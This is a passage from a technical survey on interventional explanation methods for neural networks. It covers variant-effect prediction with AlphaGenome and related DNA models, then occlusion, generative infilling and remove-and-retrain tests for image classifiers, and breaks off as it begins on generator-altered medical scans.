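| Each pair of letters in a window of one million | 4.5 × 10¹² | 143,000 years |
| Each pair in the genome up to a million letters apart | 2.7 × 10¹⁶ | 860 million years |

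Analysts usually explain a single prediction by changing only the letters near a gene or variant of interest, which takes minutes. They still give the network the whole million-letter window, because its predictions are less accurate with a shorter one.

Google DeepMind's *AlphaGenome Atlas* (2026), published in September, contains predictions for all nine billion single-letter changes across the whole genome and takes up a petabyte. Each variant has about 27,000 predictions on average, according to Switzerland Omics (2026), a genomics blog that reviewed the accompanying manuscript. Google DeepMind did not announce how many processors it used, but the calculation is easy to divide among many machines because no pass depends on another. Ten thousand processors would finish it in about ten days.

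A single window of a million letters has half a trillion pairs of positions, and each pair has nine possible double changes. The same ten thousand processors would need 14 years to test them all. Testing every pair is practical only in short stretches. A promoter of 200 letters has 179,100 double changes, which one processor could test in about two days.

Avsec and colleagues give an example of letters that matter only in combination. In one type of leukaemia, a small insertion of DNA can switch on the cancer gene TAL1, 7,500 letters away. In the normal sequence, no single change within 40 letters of the insertion site affected the predicted expression of TAL1. When they added the insertion and repeated the scan, two sites became important to the prediction. One was a binding site for the protein MYB, which earlier laboratory work had identified. The other resembled an ETS site, and its role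 is still unknown.

The Atlas changes one letter at a time in the reference genome, so it would not reveal the second site. Any patient's genome differs from the reference in millions of places. Adding up the Atlas scores for a patient's variants assumes that the variants don't interact, but an analyst can test this for a particular gene by entering the patient's own sequence into the model.

The Atlas also gives each variant a single overall score, called AVI, which a separate small network calculates from 18 inputs. Ten of these summarise AlphaGenome's predictions, and the rest include damage to proteins and how little the position has changed during evolution. The network learned to distinguish very rare variants from more common ones, on the assumption that harmful variants tend to stay rare. Google DeepMind supplies SHAP values that divide each AVI score among the inputs. These values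 explain only the small network, and they have the usual problems when inputs are correlated.

### Making the same changes in real DNA

Researchers can test these predictions by making the same changes in real DNA. In saturation mutagenesis, they make nearly every possible single-letter change in a short regulatory stretch. Most commonly, they attach each altered stretch to a reporter gene, whose activity is easy to measure, and put the combined DNA into cells. The experiment is a randomised intervention on the inputs that the network uses, and the gene expression studies mostly lacked such interventions.

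Avsec and colleagues compared AlphaGenome with a standard set of such measurements. Its predictions of DNA accessibility in the matching cell type had a correlation of 0.57 with the measured effects, so they accounted for about a third of the variation. Two older models, ChromBPNet and a group of Borzoi networks, did about as well. A regression that combined AlphaGenome's accessibility predictions from all cell types raised the correlation to 0.63, and adding other kinds of prediction raised it to 0.65. These two higher figures depend on the fitted regression, so they are less relevant to someone using the network's own scores.

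AlphaGenome matched or beat the best competing model in 25 of 26 tests of variant effects. This shows progress but doesn't establish high accuracy, because the best competitor was sometimes poor. In one test of harmful variants that affect splicing, AlphaGenome scored 0.18 and the best competitor 0.16, where a perfect score is 1. AlphaGenome lost only on a reporter experiment that measured whether rare variants disrupt splicing, where it scored 0.51 and Pangolin, a network that specialises in splicing, scored 0.54.

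The most direct test of the Atlas also involved splicing. Researchers at the Broad Institute used AVI scores to search for overlooked variants in patients with unexplained rare diseases. They found one in DNM1, a gene linked to severe childhood epilepsy. AlphaGenome predicted that the variant creates a false splice site, which would make the protein abnormally long. The team then mutated 265 letters of the gene and measured splicing for 796 variants in five cell lines. They confirmed the prediction and found nearby variants with similar effects.

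AlphaGenome's splicing score achieved 0.943 out of 1 on these 796 variants, slightly above the older networks SpliceAI (0.940) and Pangolin (0.939). The result therefore supports in silico mutagenesis for splicing in general more than it supports AlphaGenome over its competitors. Splicing may be an easier case, because many of the letters that control it lie close to the splice site.

Other laboratories have edited cells' own DNA instead of using a reporter. AVI had the highest correlation with the measured effects in eight of ten such screens. The Switzerland Omics blog points out that this success can't be credited to AlphaGenome's molecular predictions alone, because AVI also uses protein and evolutionary information. It recommends tests in which researchers choose uncertain variants and record the direction and size of each predicted effect before the experiment.

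### Comparing scores between places

A user of the Atlas may want to know which of two variants in different parts of the genome has the larger effect. *Distance-Dependent Miscalibration of AlphaGenome Regulatory Effect Scores Against Experimental Ground Truth* (preprint, 2026) tests whether the scores can be used for this. It compares AlphaGenome's expression scores with reporter measurements for 20,549 variants in 15 regulatory stretches. Each score is the logarithm of the predicted change in the target gene's expression.

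If the scores had the same scale everywhere, the ratio between the spread of the predictions and the spread of the measurements would be about the same in all 15 places. Instead, it ranged from 0.03 to 5.79 and fell with distance from the gene. The table summarises the results by distance, with medians calculated from the published figures for each stretch:

| Distance from the start of the gene | Stretches | Median ratio of predicted to measured spread | Median rank correlation |
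|---|---|---|---|
| Under 500 letters | 8 | 2.26 | 0.41 |
| Nearly 10,000 letters | 2 | 0.43 | 0.20 |
| Over 10,000 letters | 5 | 0.10 | 0.13 |

A score of 0.1 is small in the promoter of the haemoglobin gene HBB, where the typical spread of scores is 0.69, but very large in an enhancer of the gene SORT1, where the spread is 0.008. In the preprint, ranking all the variants together by the size of their scores placed a variant with a measurable effect above one without with a probability of 0.56, barely better than guessing. Dividing each score by the local spread raised this to 0.59, but with only 15 stretches of DNA, the improvement could easily be due to chance.

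Within single stretches of DNA, the preprint reports rank correlations for AlphaGenome from −0.02 to 0.52, with a median of 0.19. These results are weaker than its conclusion that the model ranks such variants well. The ranking is moderately useful in most promoters and close to useless in several enhancers. In the promoter of TERT, a gene that many cancers reactivate, the mutation C228T had the largest measured effect of 777 variants in brain tumour cells. AlphaGenome correctly predicted that it increases expression but ranked it 14th.

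Some of the shrinkage in AlphaGenome's scores with distance could be correct. A reporter experiment removes an enhancer from its usual place and puts it close to the reporter gene, whereas AlphaGenome predicts the effect on the native gene, which for the SORT1 enhancer is 123,000 letters away. A mutation could have a large effect in the experiment and a small one in the genome, where distance and other enhancers may weaken it. The preprint acknowledges that reporter activity may differ from the effect on the native gene, but it still treats the shrinking scores as an error in the network.

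The choice of output also matters. The preprint used expression scores and took the largest change across about 400 cell and tissue types, whereas AlphaGenome's correlation of 0.57 came from accessibility in the matching cell type. Karollus, Mauermeier and Gagneur (2023), in *Current sequence-based models capture gene expression determinants in promoters*, found a similar difference in Enformer, an earlier network. Enformer's expression scores had a correlation with measured effects of 0.30 in one promoter and 0.64 in another, but only 0.1 when the researchers pooled the two. Its accessibility scores were too small but had a fairly consistent scale across the genome, so they are probably better for comparing variants in different places.

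Expression scores also did poorly against reporter experiments in a smaller study. *Identifying severe COVID-19 risk variants modulating enhancer reporter activity in lung cells* examined 166 variants in active regulatory sequences, 29 of which changed reporter activity. AlphaGenome's expression scores had a correlation of −0.17 with the measured effects.

An analyst can also make the wrong intervention without noticing. Position numbers differ between versions of the reference genome, and C228T moves by 115 positions between two common versions. A query in the preprint used the old position, where the original letter it specified does not exist. AlphaGenome's online service accepted the query and returned a score for the wrong change without a warning. Checking the original letter against the reference genome first prevents this mistake.

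### Distant enhancers

Enformer takes about 196,000 letters of DNA as input, enough to include enhancers up to 98,000 letters from a gene. Karollus and colleagues tested how much of this sequence it uses by replacing the outer parts with blanks. With only the 1,001 letters around the start of each gene, it still explained about two thirds as much of the variation in gene expression. The outermost two thirds of the sequence added only about 1% to the variation it explained.

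This alone does not show that Enformer is wrong, because most strong regulatory elements are close to their genes. Karollus and colleagues therefore compared its predictions with experiments that silenced enhancers in living cells. They imitated silencing by shuffling the letters of each enhancer, and averaged the network's predictions over 25 shuffles. Silencing the median enhancer changed the measured expression of its gene by about 20%, whereas the network predicted a change of about 4%. The predicted effects shrank roughly in proportion to distance, but the measured effects did not.

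These experiments changed enhancers in their natural positions, so the explanation that may account for part of AlphaGenome's shrinking scores does not apply. An attribution that gives a distant enhancer almost no credit correctly describes Enformer, since shuffling the enhancer barely changes the output. But a biologist would be wrong to conclude that the enhancer does little in the cell, and a more careful attribution method would not prevent that mistake.

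Karollus and colleagues suggest that the training data are the cause. Sequences that look like enhancers are about equally common at every distance within 100,000 letters of a gene, but the ones that affect the gene are concentrated nearby. Because very few of the distant ones affect it, a network can reduce its average error by ignoring nearly all of them.

Newer networks have improved on this but have not solved it. AlphaGenome's window includes 465 of 471 enhancers that experiments have linked to particular genes. It identified these links better than Borzoi, a network from 2025, especially for enhancers more than 10,000 letters from the gene, and nearly matched a model trained specifically for the task. But this test measures whether a network ranks real links above false ones, which it can do even if all its predicted effects are too small. Avsec and colleagues report that both networks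 still underestimate the effects of very distant enhancers, and they list modeling elements more than 100,000 letters away as an unsolved problem.

Enhancers also work in only some cell types, and a network that takes only DNA can't make predictions for a cell type missing from its training data. Aksu and Vingron (2026), in *Context-aware sequence-to-function model of human gene regulation*, addressed this with Corgi, a network that also takes the expression of regulator genes in the cell. In new cell types, its predictions correlated at 0.40 with how far each gene's expression departed from that gene's average across cell types. An analyst can use Corgi to intervene on regulators as well as DNA letters, but for regulators she would again need a causal graph.

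### Variants that people inherit together

Biologists cannot mutate people, so they often compare people who already carry different variants. But people inherit DNA in long blocks, so nearby variants often occur together, which geneticists call linkage disequilibrium. Suppose variants A and B are 2,000 letters apart, everyone who has one also has the other, and a gene's expression is 20% lower in people with both than in people with neither. Comparing these people cannot show whether A causes the whole decrease, B does, or each causes part of it.

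In silico mutagenesis can separate variants A and B because the analyst can run the network on a sequence with only A and then on one with only B. These inputs are realistic even if no living person has either sequence, since mutations usually arise one at a time and some ancestor probably had one variant without the other. A network trained only on the reference genome also has no information about which variants people inherit together, so joint inheritance cannot cause it to confuse A with B. It may still identify the wrong variant if it has learned the wrong rules about regulation.

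Linkage is a bigger problem when researchers use human data to check the network. Avsec and colleagues compared AlphaGenome's predictions with variants associated with gene expression in tissues from human donors. They used fine-mapping, a statistical method that estimates the probability that each variant in a linked group is the cause. This evidence is useful but weaker than evidence from a laboratory mutation, because the probabilities for two perfectly linked variants depend on prior assumptions.

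On these data, the rank correlation between predicted and estimated effects was 0.49 for AlphaGenome and 0.39 for Borzoi. AlphaGenome is much better at predicting whether a variant raises or lowers expression than at predicting by how much. For one set of 17,675 effects, the correlation was 0.50, but it fell to 0.10 when Avsec and colleagues ignored whether each effect was an increase or a decrease. AlphaGenome does better on variants with very high scores, for which the correlation was 0.73.

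Picking the cause from a group of linked variants is a different task. AlphaGenome's expression scores were no better than Borzoi's at distinguishing likely causes from other variants at similar distances from the gene. AlphaGenome scored 0.68, where guessing would score 0.5. Training a second model on all of AlphaGenome's outputs raised the score to 0.75.

Avsec and colleagues also tried to predict the direction of effect for 18,537 groups of linked variants that earlier studies had associated with diseases and other traits. AlphaGenome made a confident prediction for at least one variant in 49% of the groups. When they weighted each variant by the probability that it was the cause, the share fell to 11%. The lower figure is more relevant to explaining a disease association, because a confident prediction about a linked variant that isn't the cause doesn't explain the association.

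Rare variants cause a related problem, because too few people carry each one to study it alone. So geneticists test rare variants in groups, but harmless variants dilute the effect of the others. Switzerland Omics describes a test of the Atlas on the blood proteins of up to 54,189 people in the UK Biobank, a large British health study. One region near the gene PLA2G7 had 526 rare variants and no significant association. Keeping only the variants in the top 1% of AVI scores left four, and people who carried them had levels of the protein 1.73 standard deviations lower.

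With this kind of filtering, the study as a whole found 22% more associations between groups of rare non-coding variants and proteins. These results show that the scores are good at selecting variants that matter, but confirming that any one of the four PLA2G7 variants works as AlphaGenome predicts would require editing each variant separately.

### Differences between people

Predicting which people express a gene more is harder than predicting which genes are highly expressed. Karollus and colleagues found that a gene's expression typically differs from the overall average by about fourfold, while the same gene's expression differs between tissues by about 1.5-fold. Enformer's predictions were typically off by about twofold, which is accurate enough to tell many genes apart, but a common variant often changes a gene's expression by much less than that.

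In 2023, groups led by Huang and Sasse found that networks trained on the reference genome often got the direction of differences in gene expression between people wrong. If the network reverses the effect of the main variant near a gene, it predicts higher expression for the people who have lower expression. In silico mutagenesis would accurately measure the variant's effect in the network, which is the opposite of its effect in people. AlphaGenome has better results on single variants, but Google DeepMind has not validated it for predictions from personal genomes, so it may still have this problem.

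One remedy is to continue training (fine-tune) a network on many people's genomes. Earlier attempts with about 1,000 people gave good predictions for the genes in the training data but failed on other genes. *Fine-tuning sequence to function deep learning models on large-scale proteomic data* (Vaz, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used UK Biobank data on 54,219 people to fine-tune a separate copy of Borzoi for each of 150 genes, to predict the level of the gene's protein in blood.

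For people outside the training data, the fine-tuned networks explained an average of 62% of the variation in protein levels, compared with 22% when only the final layers were trained on these data. The networks also used each person's age, sex, body mass index and other measurements, so not all of this came from DNA. Fine-tuning fixed most of the earlier failure for these genes, but a simple linear model that adds up the effects of variants did nearly as well, explaining 60%.

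A deep network's main advantage should be on genes it has not trained on, where the linear model has no effects to add up. Vaz and colleagues fine-tuned further networks on 100 to 300 genes together and tested them on new genes in new people. Unlike the earlier fine-tuned networks, these did better than the original Borzoi, but none was very accurate. Adding more genes or people did not always help.

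Vaz and colleagues then used in silico mutagenesis to find the variants with the largest effects on each single-gene network. In 67% of cases these were rare, with a frequency below 1% in the population. Replacing all rare variants with the reference letter only slightly reduced prediction accuracy. A rare variant can greatly change the prediction for a person who carries it but barely affect average accuracy, because so few people carry it. Replacing every variant with a frequency below 5% reduced accuracy much more.

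Fine-tuning on data from people also brings linkage back into the training data. If A and B nearly always occur together and only A affects the protein, a network can predict almost equally well from B. In silico mutagenesis would then correctly attribute the prediction to B, although changing B in a cell would not affect the protein. The fine-tuned networks seem to do this less than the linear model, since 19% of their most important variants were in strong linkage with one another, compared with 47% for the linear model. But this shows only that the networks rely on fewer linked variants, and the one they rely on in each group could still be the wrong one.

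Vaz and colleagues also compared the network's predicted effects with those estimated by fine-mapping and found a rank correlation of 0.58. The fine-mapped effects came from the same UK Biobank protein project as the training data, so the network and the fine-mapping could share mistakes about linked variants. Editing A and B separately in cells and measuring the protein would be an independent check.

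## Photographs with regions covered or removed

Unlike a DNA letter, a region of a photograph has no natural substitute. To find out how much a dog's head matters to a classifier, an analyst covers the head with something else, runs the network and records how far the score for "dog" falls. Researchers call this occlusion. It is the intervention do(region = filling), and the attribution is

effect of region r = f(x) − f(x with r covered)

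Pixels don't cause one another, so the analyst doesn't need a causal graph. But correlations between pixels still affect the result, because the uncovered pixels often contain much of the same information as the covered ones.

A photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has 50,176 pixels, or 196 square patches of 16 by 16 pixels. The number of forward passes depends on what the analyst covers:

| What the analyst covers | Forward passes | Time at 1,000 passes a second |
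|---|---|---|
| Each patch | 196 | 0.2 seconds |
| Each pair of patches | 19,110 | 19 seconds |
| Each pixel | 50,176 | 50 seconds |
| Every subset of the 196 patches | 10⁵⁹ | 3 × 10⁴⁸ years |

Covering one pixel at a time is computationally feasible but reveals little, because neighbouring pixels usually look almost the same. Covering one patch at a time works better, but finding regions that can replace each other still requires covering combinations of patches, and nobody can test more than a tiny fraction of those.

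### Choosing the filling

Suppose a classifier gives the label "dog" a score of 0.90 for a photograph of a dog on a lawn. Covering the head in three ways might give these results:

| Filling | Score for "dog" | Attribution to the head | What the attribution measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grey | 0.20 | 0.70 | The effect of having the head there instead of a grey square |
| Blur | 0.60 | 0.30 | The effect of fine detail, since colour and rough shape remain |
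| Generated from the surroundings | 0.85 | 0.05 | The effect of this head compared with what the rest of the picture suggests |

The third score is high because an image generator given a dog's body will usually fill in another dog's head. All three attributions are correct for the same network and region.

Filling a covered region with generated content corresponds to the conditional version of Shapley values, so a part the network relies on can get almost no credit if its surroundings predict it. The result also depends on the region's size. If the analyst covers a whole dog on a lawn, the generator will probably fill the region with more lawn, and the network's score for "dog" will drop sharply.

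There is still no standard way to fill the covered or removed region. *3D ReX* (2025), a paper on brain scans, states that what counts as a meaningful occlusion is an open question and often depends on the data, the task and the network.

### Classifiers that react to the mask

Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022), in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, measured how much the covering itself affects a classifier. They removed more and more patches from each of 10,000 ImageNet photographs. For a ResNet-50, a convolutional network, they painted the patches black. With half of each photograph gone, the predictions shifted towards a few unrelated classes, such as maze, crossword puzzle and carton. The network seemed to be classifying the pattern of black squares. It often changed its prediction even when the researchers removed the least relevant patches first.

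A vision transformer processes a photograph as a set of patches, so an analyst can leave some out without painting over them. Jain and colleagues did this with a transformer of similar size, and it usually kept its original prediction even when large parts of the image were missing. When the prediction changed, the new class was usually related to the old one, such as sea slug instead of flatworm.

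The bias also affects attributions. LIME explains a prediction on a photograph by covering many combinations of regions, and Jain and colleagues ran it with eight different fill colours. For the ResNet, the most important regions under two colours agreed hardly more than random choices would. The researchers then removed the top-ranked regions to see how quickly the prediction changed. The ResNet's own explanation did no better than a random one or one computed for the transformer, whereas the transformer's own explanation clearly did best on the transformer.

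Part of this contrast is true by construction, because the transformer's explanations cannot vary with the fill colour when there is no fill. The remaining patches also keep their position labels, so a transformer could in principle still detect the shape of the gap. But the transformer still did better on the test of removing top-ranked regions, which does not depend on fill colours.

Training a ResNet on photographs with half the patches blacked out largely fixed the problem. The training took about 20 hours on four graphics processors, which is reasonable when building a classifier, but retraining does not help someone who has to explain a classifier already in use.

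### Generated fillings

Before that study, Chang, Creager and colleagues (2018), in *Explaining Image Classifiers by Counterfactual Generation*, tried to avoid strange-looking inputs by filling the gaps with an image generator. Their method, FIDO, searches for the smallest region that keeps the classifier's score high when the generator fills in everything else. For each cell of a 56 by 56 grid, it learns a probability of keeping the original pixels. At each of 300 steps, it draws random masks, fills the gaps, runs the classifier and adjusts the probabilities.

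Processing one photograph took about a minute on a single graphics processor, so the 50,000 photographs normally used to test ImageNet classifiers would take about 35 days. Chang and colleagues also searched for the smallest region whose removal sharply lowers the score, but this produced more artefacts. They suspect that lowering a score is too easy, because many odd changes to an image will raise the score of one of the other 999 classes.

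One study compared ways of filling in removed regions on 1,971 photographs by measuring how much of the highlighted region fell outside a box that people had drawn around the object. The strongest generator did best, ahead of average colour, blur and random noise. This is only indirect evidence, because the box shows where the object is and a classifier may rely on the background.

In a second test, on 1,533 photographs, they removed pixels in order of importance and filled each gap with the same generator. FIDO with this generator needed the fewest pixels to lower the score. Using the same generator in the method and the test gives that version an advantage, but versions of FIDO with two simpler generators also did better than those that used blur or noise.

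In *Explaining image classifiers by removing input features using generative models*, Agarwal and Nguyen (2019) added a generator to three existing attribution methods. All three produced more plausible images, scored better on three measures of accuracy and became less sensitive to their settings, both on ImageNet and on Places365, a collection of scenes. However, the attribution now depends on a second network, and any mistake in the region it paints affects the result.

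More recent generators can also search for a filling that changes the classifier's decision. *Rethinking Visual Counterfactual Explanations Through Region Constraint* (2024) repaints a chosen region and leaves the rest of the image unchanged, using the classifier's gradients to guide the new content. These gradients are unreliable on noisy, half-finished images because the classifier wasn't trained on images like them, so the method first estimates the finished image. The result shows content that could change the classification if it appeared in the region, whereas FIDO averages over what would normally appear there.

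### Removing pixels and retraining

For photographs, the usual test of faithfulness is a deletion score, which measures how quickly the classifier's confidence falls as researchers remove pixels, starting with the highest-ranked. An insertion score measures how quickly confidence rises as they add pixels to a blank image in the same order. Both scores rely on images unlike those the classifier was trained on.

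In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) replaced a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet images with the average colour. This cut a ResNet-50's accuracy from 76.7% to 0.5%, but a new network trained on such images reached 63.5%. Most of the drop therefore came from the unfamiliar look of the images, since the remaining 10% of pixels still contained most of the information needed to classify the images.

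"A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks" proposed a test called remove-and-retrain, or ROAR. The test used each attribution method to rank the pixels of every training and test photograph, replaced the top 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% with the average colour, and trained a new ResNet-50 from scratch. If a method finds the informative pixels, the new network should do badly.

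The study tested 18 ways of ranking pixels on three collections of photographs. One version of the test removed the top pixels, and a second kept them and removed the rest. Together, the two versions produced 540 altered data sets. Hooker and colleagues trained five networks on each, or 2,700 in total. Jain and colleagues needed 20 hours to train each ResNet-50. At that rate, the 900 ImageNet networks alone would occupy a machine with four graphics processors for two years. Testing a single new method on ImageNet would require training 25 networks, which would take three weeks.

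The table shows the accuracy of the retrained ImageNet networks, where lower is better for the attribution method:

| Pixels removed first | 50% removed | 90% removed |
|---|---|---|
| Random pixels | 69.1% | 63.5% |
| Edges, found by a fixed filter | 71.6% | 65.9% |
| Largest gradient | 71.0% | 66.8% |
| Integrated gradients | 72.0% | 68.2% |
| Guided backpropagation | 71.2% | 70.4% |
| SmoothGrad-Squared | 41.6% | 11.1% |
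| VarGrad | 39.2% | 10.4% |

The three common methods in the middle of the table did worse than random removal. SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad did far better. Both compute gradients for 15 noisy copies of the photograph. SmoothGrad-Squared averages the squared gradients, and VarGrad takes the variance of the gradients. The original SmoothGrad, which averages the gradients without squaring them, did no better than random removal.

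The test can penalise a correct attribution because the retrained network may use different features from the original. Suppose a classifier recognises a species of bird by its beak and ignores its feet, although the feet would serve equally well. If a correct attribution marks the beak and the beak is removed, the new network learns to use the feet, so its accuracy stays high and the attribution scores badly. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge this limitation but argue that a fall in accuracy still makes it very likely that the removed pixels were informative to the original network, and that testing several levels of removal can reveal redundant inputs. *GANMEX* (2020) treats the test as a measure of how well a method finds the key features of the data set. ROAR comes closer to testing this than to testing whether an attribution identifies the features the original model uses.

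Another problem is that the test strongly rewards masks that remove solid blocks, as Song, Cha and Seo found in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023; revised version presented in 2026). They removed a random half of each image in a collection of bird photographs and retrained. Accuracy was 71% when they removed scattered pixels and 28% when they removed a single rectangle of the same total area, though neither mask contained any information about a network.

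Blurring an attribution map makes its mask more solid without adding information about the network. Song and colleagues blurred nine kinds of map on three data sets. Blurring improved the average score in 76 of 81 comparisons, and in 78 of 81 for ROAD, a later variant of the test designed to reduce such distortions. Some improvements were small. Across the unblurred maps, smoothness alone accounted for 82% to 95% of the variation in retrained accuracy.

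*Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) had already reported the same effect when smoothing its own maps raised them to the level of the best competing methods. It ran the test only on CIFAR-10, a dataset of tiny images, because retraining takes so much computation.

This casts some doubt on the success of SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad. Hooker and colleagues noticed that both tend to remove whole objects, while the weaker methods remove scattered pixels. Song and colleagues did not repeat the ImageNet experiment, so it is unclear how much of the large gap between the two groups of methods comes from the shape of the masks. Comparing each method with random blocks of similar shape would help settle this.

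### Small sets of pixels that are enough

*Causal Explanations for Image Classifiers* (Chockler, Kelly and colleagues, 2024) presents ReX, a tool that looks for a small set of pixels that is enough to produce the original classification when everything else is covered. ReX uses the theory of actual causation, which defines what it means for one particular event to cause another, including when either of two causes would have been enough. It starts from a fully covered photograph and finds which pixels restore the original class, so it can detect a region that matters even if another region could replace it.

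Each part of the image gets a degree of responsibility, equal to one divided by the number of parts in the smallest sufficient set that contains it. In an example from *You Only Explain Once* (2023), a part that is sufficient on its own has a responsibility of 1, while five parts that are needed together have a responsibility of 1/5 each.

ReX divides the photograph at random into four rectangles and runs the classifier on every combination of them. Suppose the classifier still outputs "bus" when only the two left-hand rectangles are visible, but not when only one of them is. Each then has a responsibility of 1/2. ReX divides one of them into four again while leaving the other visible, then does the reverse. It stops when the rectangles contain fewer than ten pixels or all four have equal responsibility. After 20 random starts, it averages the results, ranks the pixels and uncovers them in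 order until the classifier outputs the original class again.

Finding an exactly minimal set is computationally intractable, so ReX only approximates one. The number of forward passes is at most proportional to 2ˢnN, where s is the number of rectangles per division, n the number of pixels and N the number of starts. *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations* (2026) gives the same bound for ReX on medical images. With four rectangles, 50,176 pixels and 20 starts, the product is 16 million, and that many passes would take four and a half hours at a thousand a second. In practice ReX needs far fewer passes because it ignores most of the image. If one rectangle is enough at every stage, seven rounds of 15 combinations from each of 20 starts take only 2,100 passes. Chockler and colleagues measured about six seconds per photograph, including the final search.

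They compared ReX with other methods by uncovering pixels in each method's order until the class returned. These are the average shares of an ImageNet photograph that the classifier needed:

| Method | ResNet-50 | Vision transformer | ConvNeXt |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReX | 3.3% | 16.9% | 2.9% |
| Grad-CAM | 4.9% | 62.8% | 3.4% |
| LIME | 6.5% | 22.5% | 4.9% |
| RISE | 10.3% | 33.6% | 6.2% |
| Integrated gradients | 40.6% | 47.1% | 34.1% |
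| Kernel SHAP | 66.9% | 54.8% | 43.6% |

Grad-CAM uses gradients in one of the network's last layers, and RISE averages the results of many random masks. ReX found the smallest sufficient sets for all three classifiers, but it specifically searches for small sufficient sets, while the other methods serve different purposes.

ReX did less well on deletion scores. For the ResNet-50, it came first of nine methods on insertion but sixth on deletion. GradientSHAP, a gradient-based estimate of Shapley values, came first on deletion and sixth on insertion. Chockler and colleagues argue that deletion is a poor measure when a photograph contains several sufficient sets. ReX found four in a picture of a starfish, for example. Removing one leaves three others, so the network's confidence stays high even if the ranking is right.

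This argument is convenient for ReX but seems correct. A ranking that scatters its top pixels over the image can damage all four sets at once, and it also produces the kind of speckled images that sharply reduced accuracy in Hooker and colleagues' experiment. Deletion without retraining may therefore favour scattered masks, while remove-and-retrain favours solid ones.

A sufficient set can also be a fragile explanation. Kelly and Chockler (2025), in *Sufficient, Necessary and Complete Causal Explanations in Image Classification*, show a set of pixels that a ResNet-50 classifies as a ladybug. Uncovering at most 20 more pixels changes the class to a newt, although the model classifies the whole photograph as a ladybug. In another example, the sufficient set for a washbasin produces that class with a confidence of only 0.04, compared with 0.6 for the full image.

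They therefore extended ReX to find sets of pixels that are also necessary, meaning that covering them changes the class, and sets that restore the original confidence. For the washbasin, restoring the confidence took 82% of the image. A smaller set gave a confidence of 0.76, and adding more pixels lowered it to 0.6, even though the classifier also labelled those pixels a washbasin on their own. Computing all these sets took about six seconds per photograph. These sets are more informative than a single small patch, which could suggest that the classifier ignores the rest of the picture.

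In *I Am Big, You Are Little; I Am Right, You Are Wrong*, Kelly, Chanchal and Blake (2025) ran ReX on 15 classifiers with 1,000 ImageNet photographs. Older Inception networks needed about 24% of the image on average, while the large ConvNeXt and EVA networks needed 5% to 8%. Every classifier needed more pixels for photographs it misclassified.

It is unclear what these sizes mean. Kelly and colleagues suggest that very small sets may indicate overfitting in large networks. They also point out that virtually every image ReX creates is off-distribution, and that a small set seems to indicate a network that copes well with such images, which would be a strength rather than a fault. The sizes also vary within a type of network. In this study, the three vision transformers needed 10% to 16% of the image and the three ResNets needed 13% to 14%, whereas Chockler and colleagues found 17% for their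 transformer and 3% for their ResNet.

### Cutting connections inside the network

Another way to avoid strange-looking photographs is to leave the photograph alone and intervene on the network. Ahmad, Béreux and colleagues (2024), in *Causal Analysis for Robust Interpretability of Neural Networks*, do this by cutting connections between layers. They begin at the output for one class, such as "white wolf". For each channel in the layer below, they set its connections to that output to zero, run the network on photographs of the class and measure the change in the score:

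effect of channel j = score with j's connections cut − normal score

A statistical test then picks out the channels whose average effect differs from zero. The researchers call a channel critical if cutting it lowers the score and harmful if cutting it raises the score. They then move down one layer, cut only the connections that lead to critical channels, and repeat this layer by layer towards the input.

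The number of interventions depends on the number of channels, not pixels. A ResNet-18 has about 3,900 channels in its main layers, so testing each on 25 photographs takes around 98,000 passes, or a minute and a half per class. At the researchers' 5% significance threshold, about 195 channels would appear significant by chance if none had any effect.

The critical channels seem to matter. In four ImageNet classifiers, disabling less than 20% of them sharply reduced accuracy on the class in question. Disabling half of them affected at most 3.8% of all neurons. Weakening connections instead of cutting them barely changed the results, with at least 98% of the selected channels appearing in every run. The ImageNet tests covered only ten classes, and the researchers left transformers to future work.

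To explain a photograph, Ahmad and colleagues then map the responses of critical channels back onto the image. These maps changed much less than those of competing methods when the researchers added noise to the photograph. On ImageNet, the maps were about as faithful as the others when the researchers covered the highest-ranked regions. The causal evidence is stronger for the channels than for the maps, because the researchers intervened on the channels, and a map only shows where those channels respond. Cutting a channel also puts the network in an unusual state, even if the photograph is normal.

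### Pictures with known answers

Researchers can check attribution methods against a known answer if they make the pictures themselves. Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth did this in *FunnyBirds* (2023), a benchmark of computer-drawn birds from 50 invented species that differ in their beaks, eyes, feet, tails and wings. The researchers can redraw a bird without its beak, rather than cover the beak with a grey square, and measure how much the classifier's output changes. They can then compare this change with the importance that an attribution method gives to the beak. They tested 24 combinations of classifiers and explanation methods in this way.

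A simpler approach is to add something irrelevant to a photograph and check whether the explanation avoids it. Chockler and colleagues pasted black patches onto ImageNet photographs in places where they did not change the classification. For the ResNet-50, 97% of the pixels in ReX's sufficient sets lay outside the patch, compared with 85% to 92% for the other methods. Kernel SHAP's sets covered two thirds of the image but had only 8% of their pixels inside the patch, which suggests that the patches took up around a tenth of each picture. Choosing pixels at random would then put about 90% of them outside the patch, so most of the methods were no better than chance at avoiding it.

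However, the test may be easy for ReX. Covering a uniform black patch with another uniform colour changes little, so a method based on covering regions is unlikely to rate the patch as important. A patch with a detailed but irrelevant pattern would be a harder test.

Data with a known correct answer can also reveal faults in an evaluation method. Hooker and colleagues created data with 16 inputs, only four of them informative, and ranked the useless ones first. Accuracy fell quickly when they removed inputs in this order without retraining the model, which made the worst possible ranking look good. When they retrained the model, accuracy held until they had removed all 12 useless inputs.

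Rankings of methods on drawn birds may not carry over to real photographs, because rankings often change even between real data sets and classifiers. Grad-CAM needed the second-smallest share of an ImageNet photograph for the ResNet-50 and the largest for the vision transformer. In the remove-and-retrain tests, SmoothGrad-Squared worked best with ordinary gradients on ImageNet but with guided backpropagation on photographs of birds. Real photographs also contain backgrounds, textures and overlapping clues that the five parts of a drawn bird do not capture. Drawn birds are still useful for finding faults, because a method that gives credit to a beak the classifier ignores is clearly wrong. Choosing a method for a particular classifier requires tests on that classifier, with photographs like those it will receive.

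## Medical scans and faces altered by an image generator

Covering part of a chest X-ray can show which region a classifier relies on, but a doctor may want to know how the classifier responds to the patient's disease, age or sex. These attributes often have no fixed place in the image. Age, for example, can affect the bones, heart and lungs together, so an analyst cannot remove it by covering one region. She can instead change the attribute, have an image generator redraw the scan to match, and compare the classifier's outputs on the two scans. The 2019 digit generator also redrew images under interventions, but that work did not measure how a classifier responded to them.

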